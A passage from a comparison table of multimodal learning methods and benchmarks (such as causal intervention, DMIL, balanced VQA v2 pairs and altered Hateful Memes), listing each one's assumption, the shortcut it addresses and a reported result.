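| MMCI and CaMIB | Learned "shortcut" features can stand in for an unobserved confounder | Reliance on irrelevant features; tested mainly on links between words and sentiment | 2 and 3 points more than ITHP on shifted CMU-MOSI |
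| DMIL | Features that predict nothing alone are the source of synergy | No particular kind | 2.4 and 0.7 points more than an ensemble without interactions on new classes |
| Balanced picture pairs (VQA v2) | Changing the picture and the answer makes the question alone insufficient | Question-only shortcuts | Rules such as "what sport" plus a racket still fit the validation data |
| Altered memes (Hateful Memes) | The replacement makes the meme harmless | Shortcuts based on the caption or picture alone | Ordinary fusion reached 66.4% overall and 33.8% where single-modality models failed |
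| Synthetic tasks (Fusion Anything) | Real tasks resemble the synthetic ones | Chance interactions | Competitive with specialised models on 18 real datasets |
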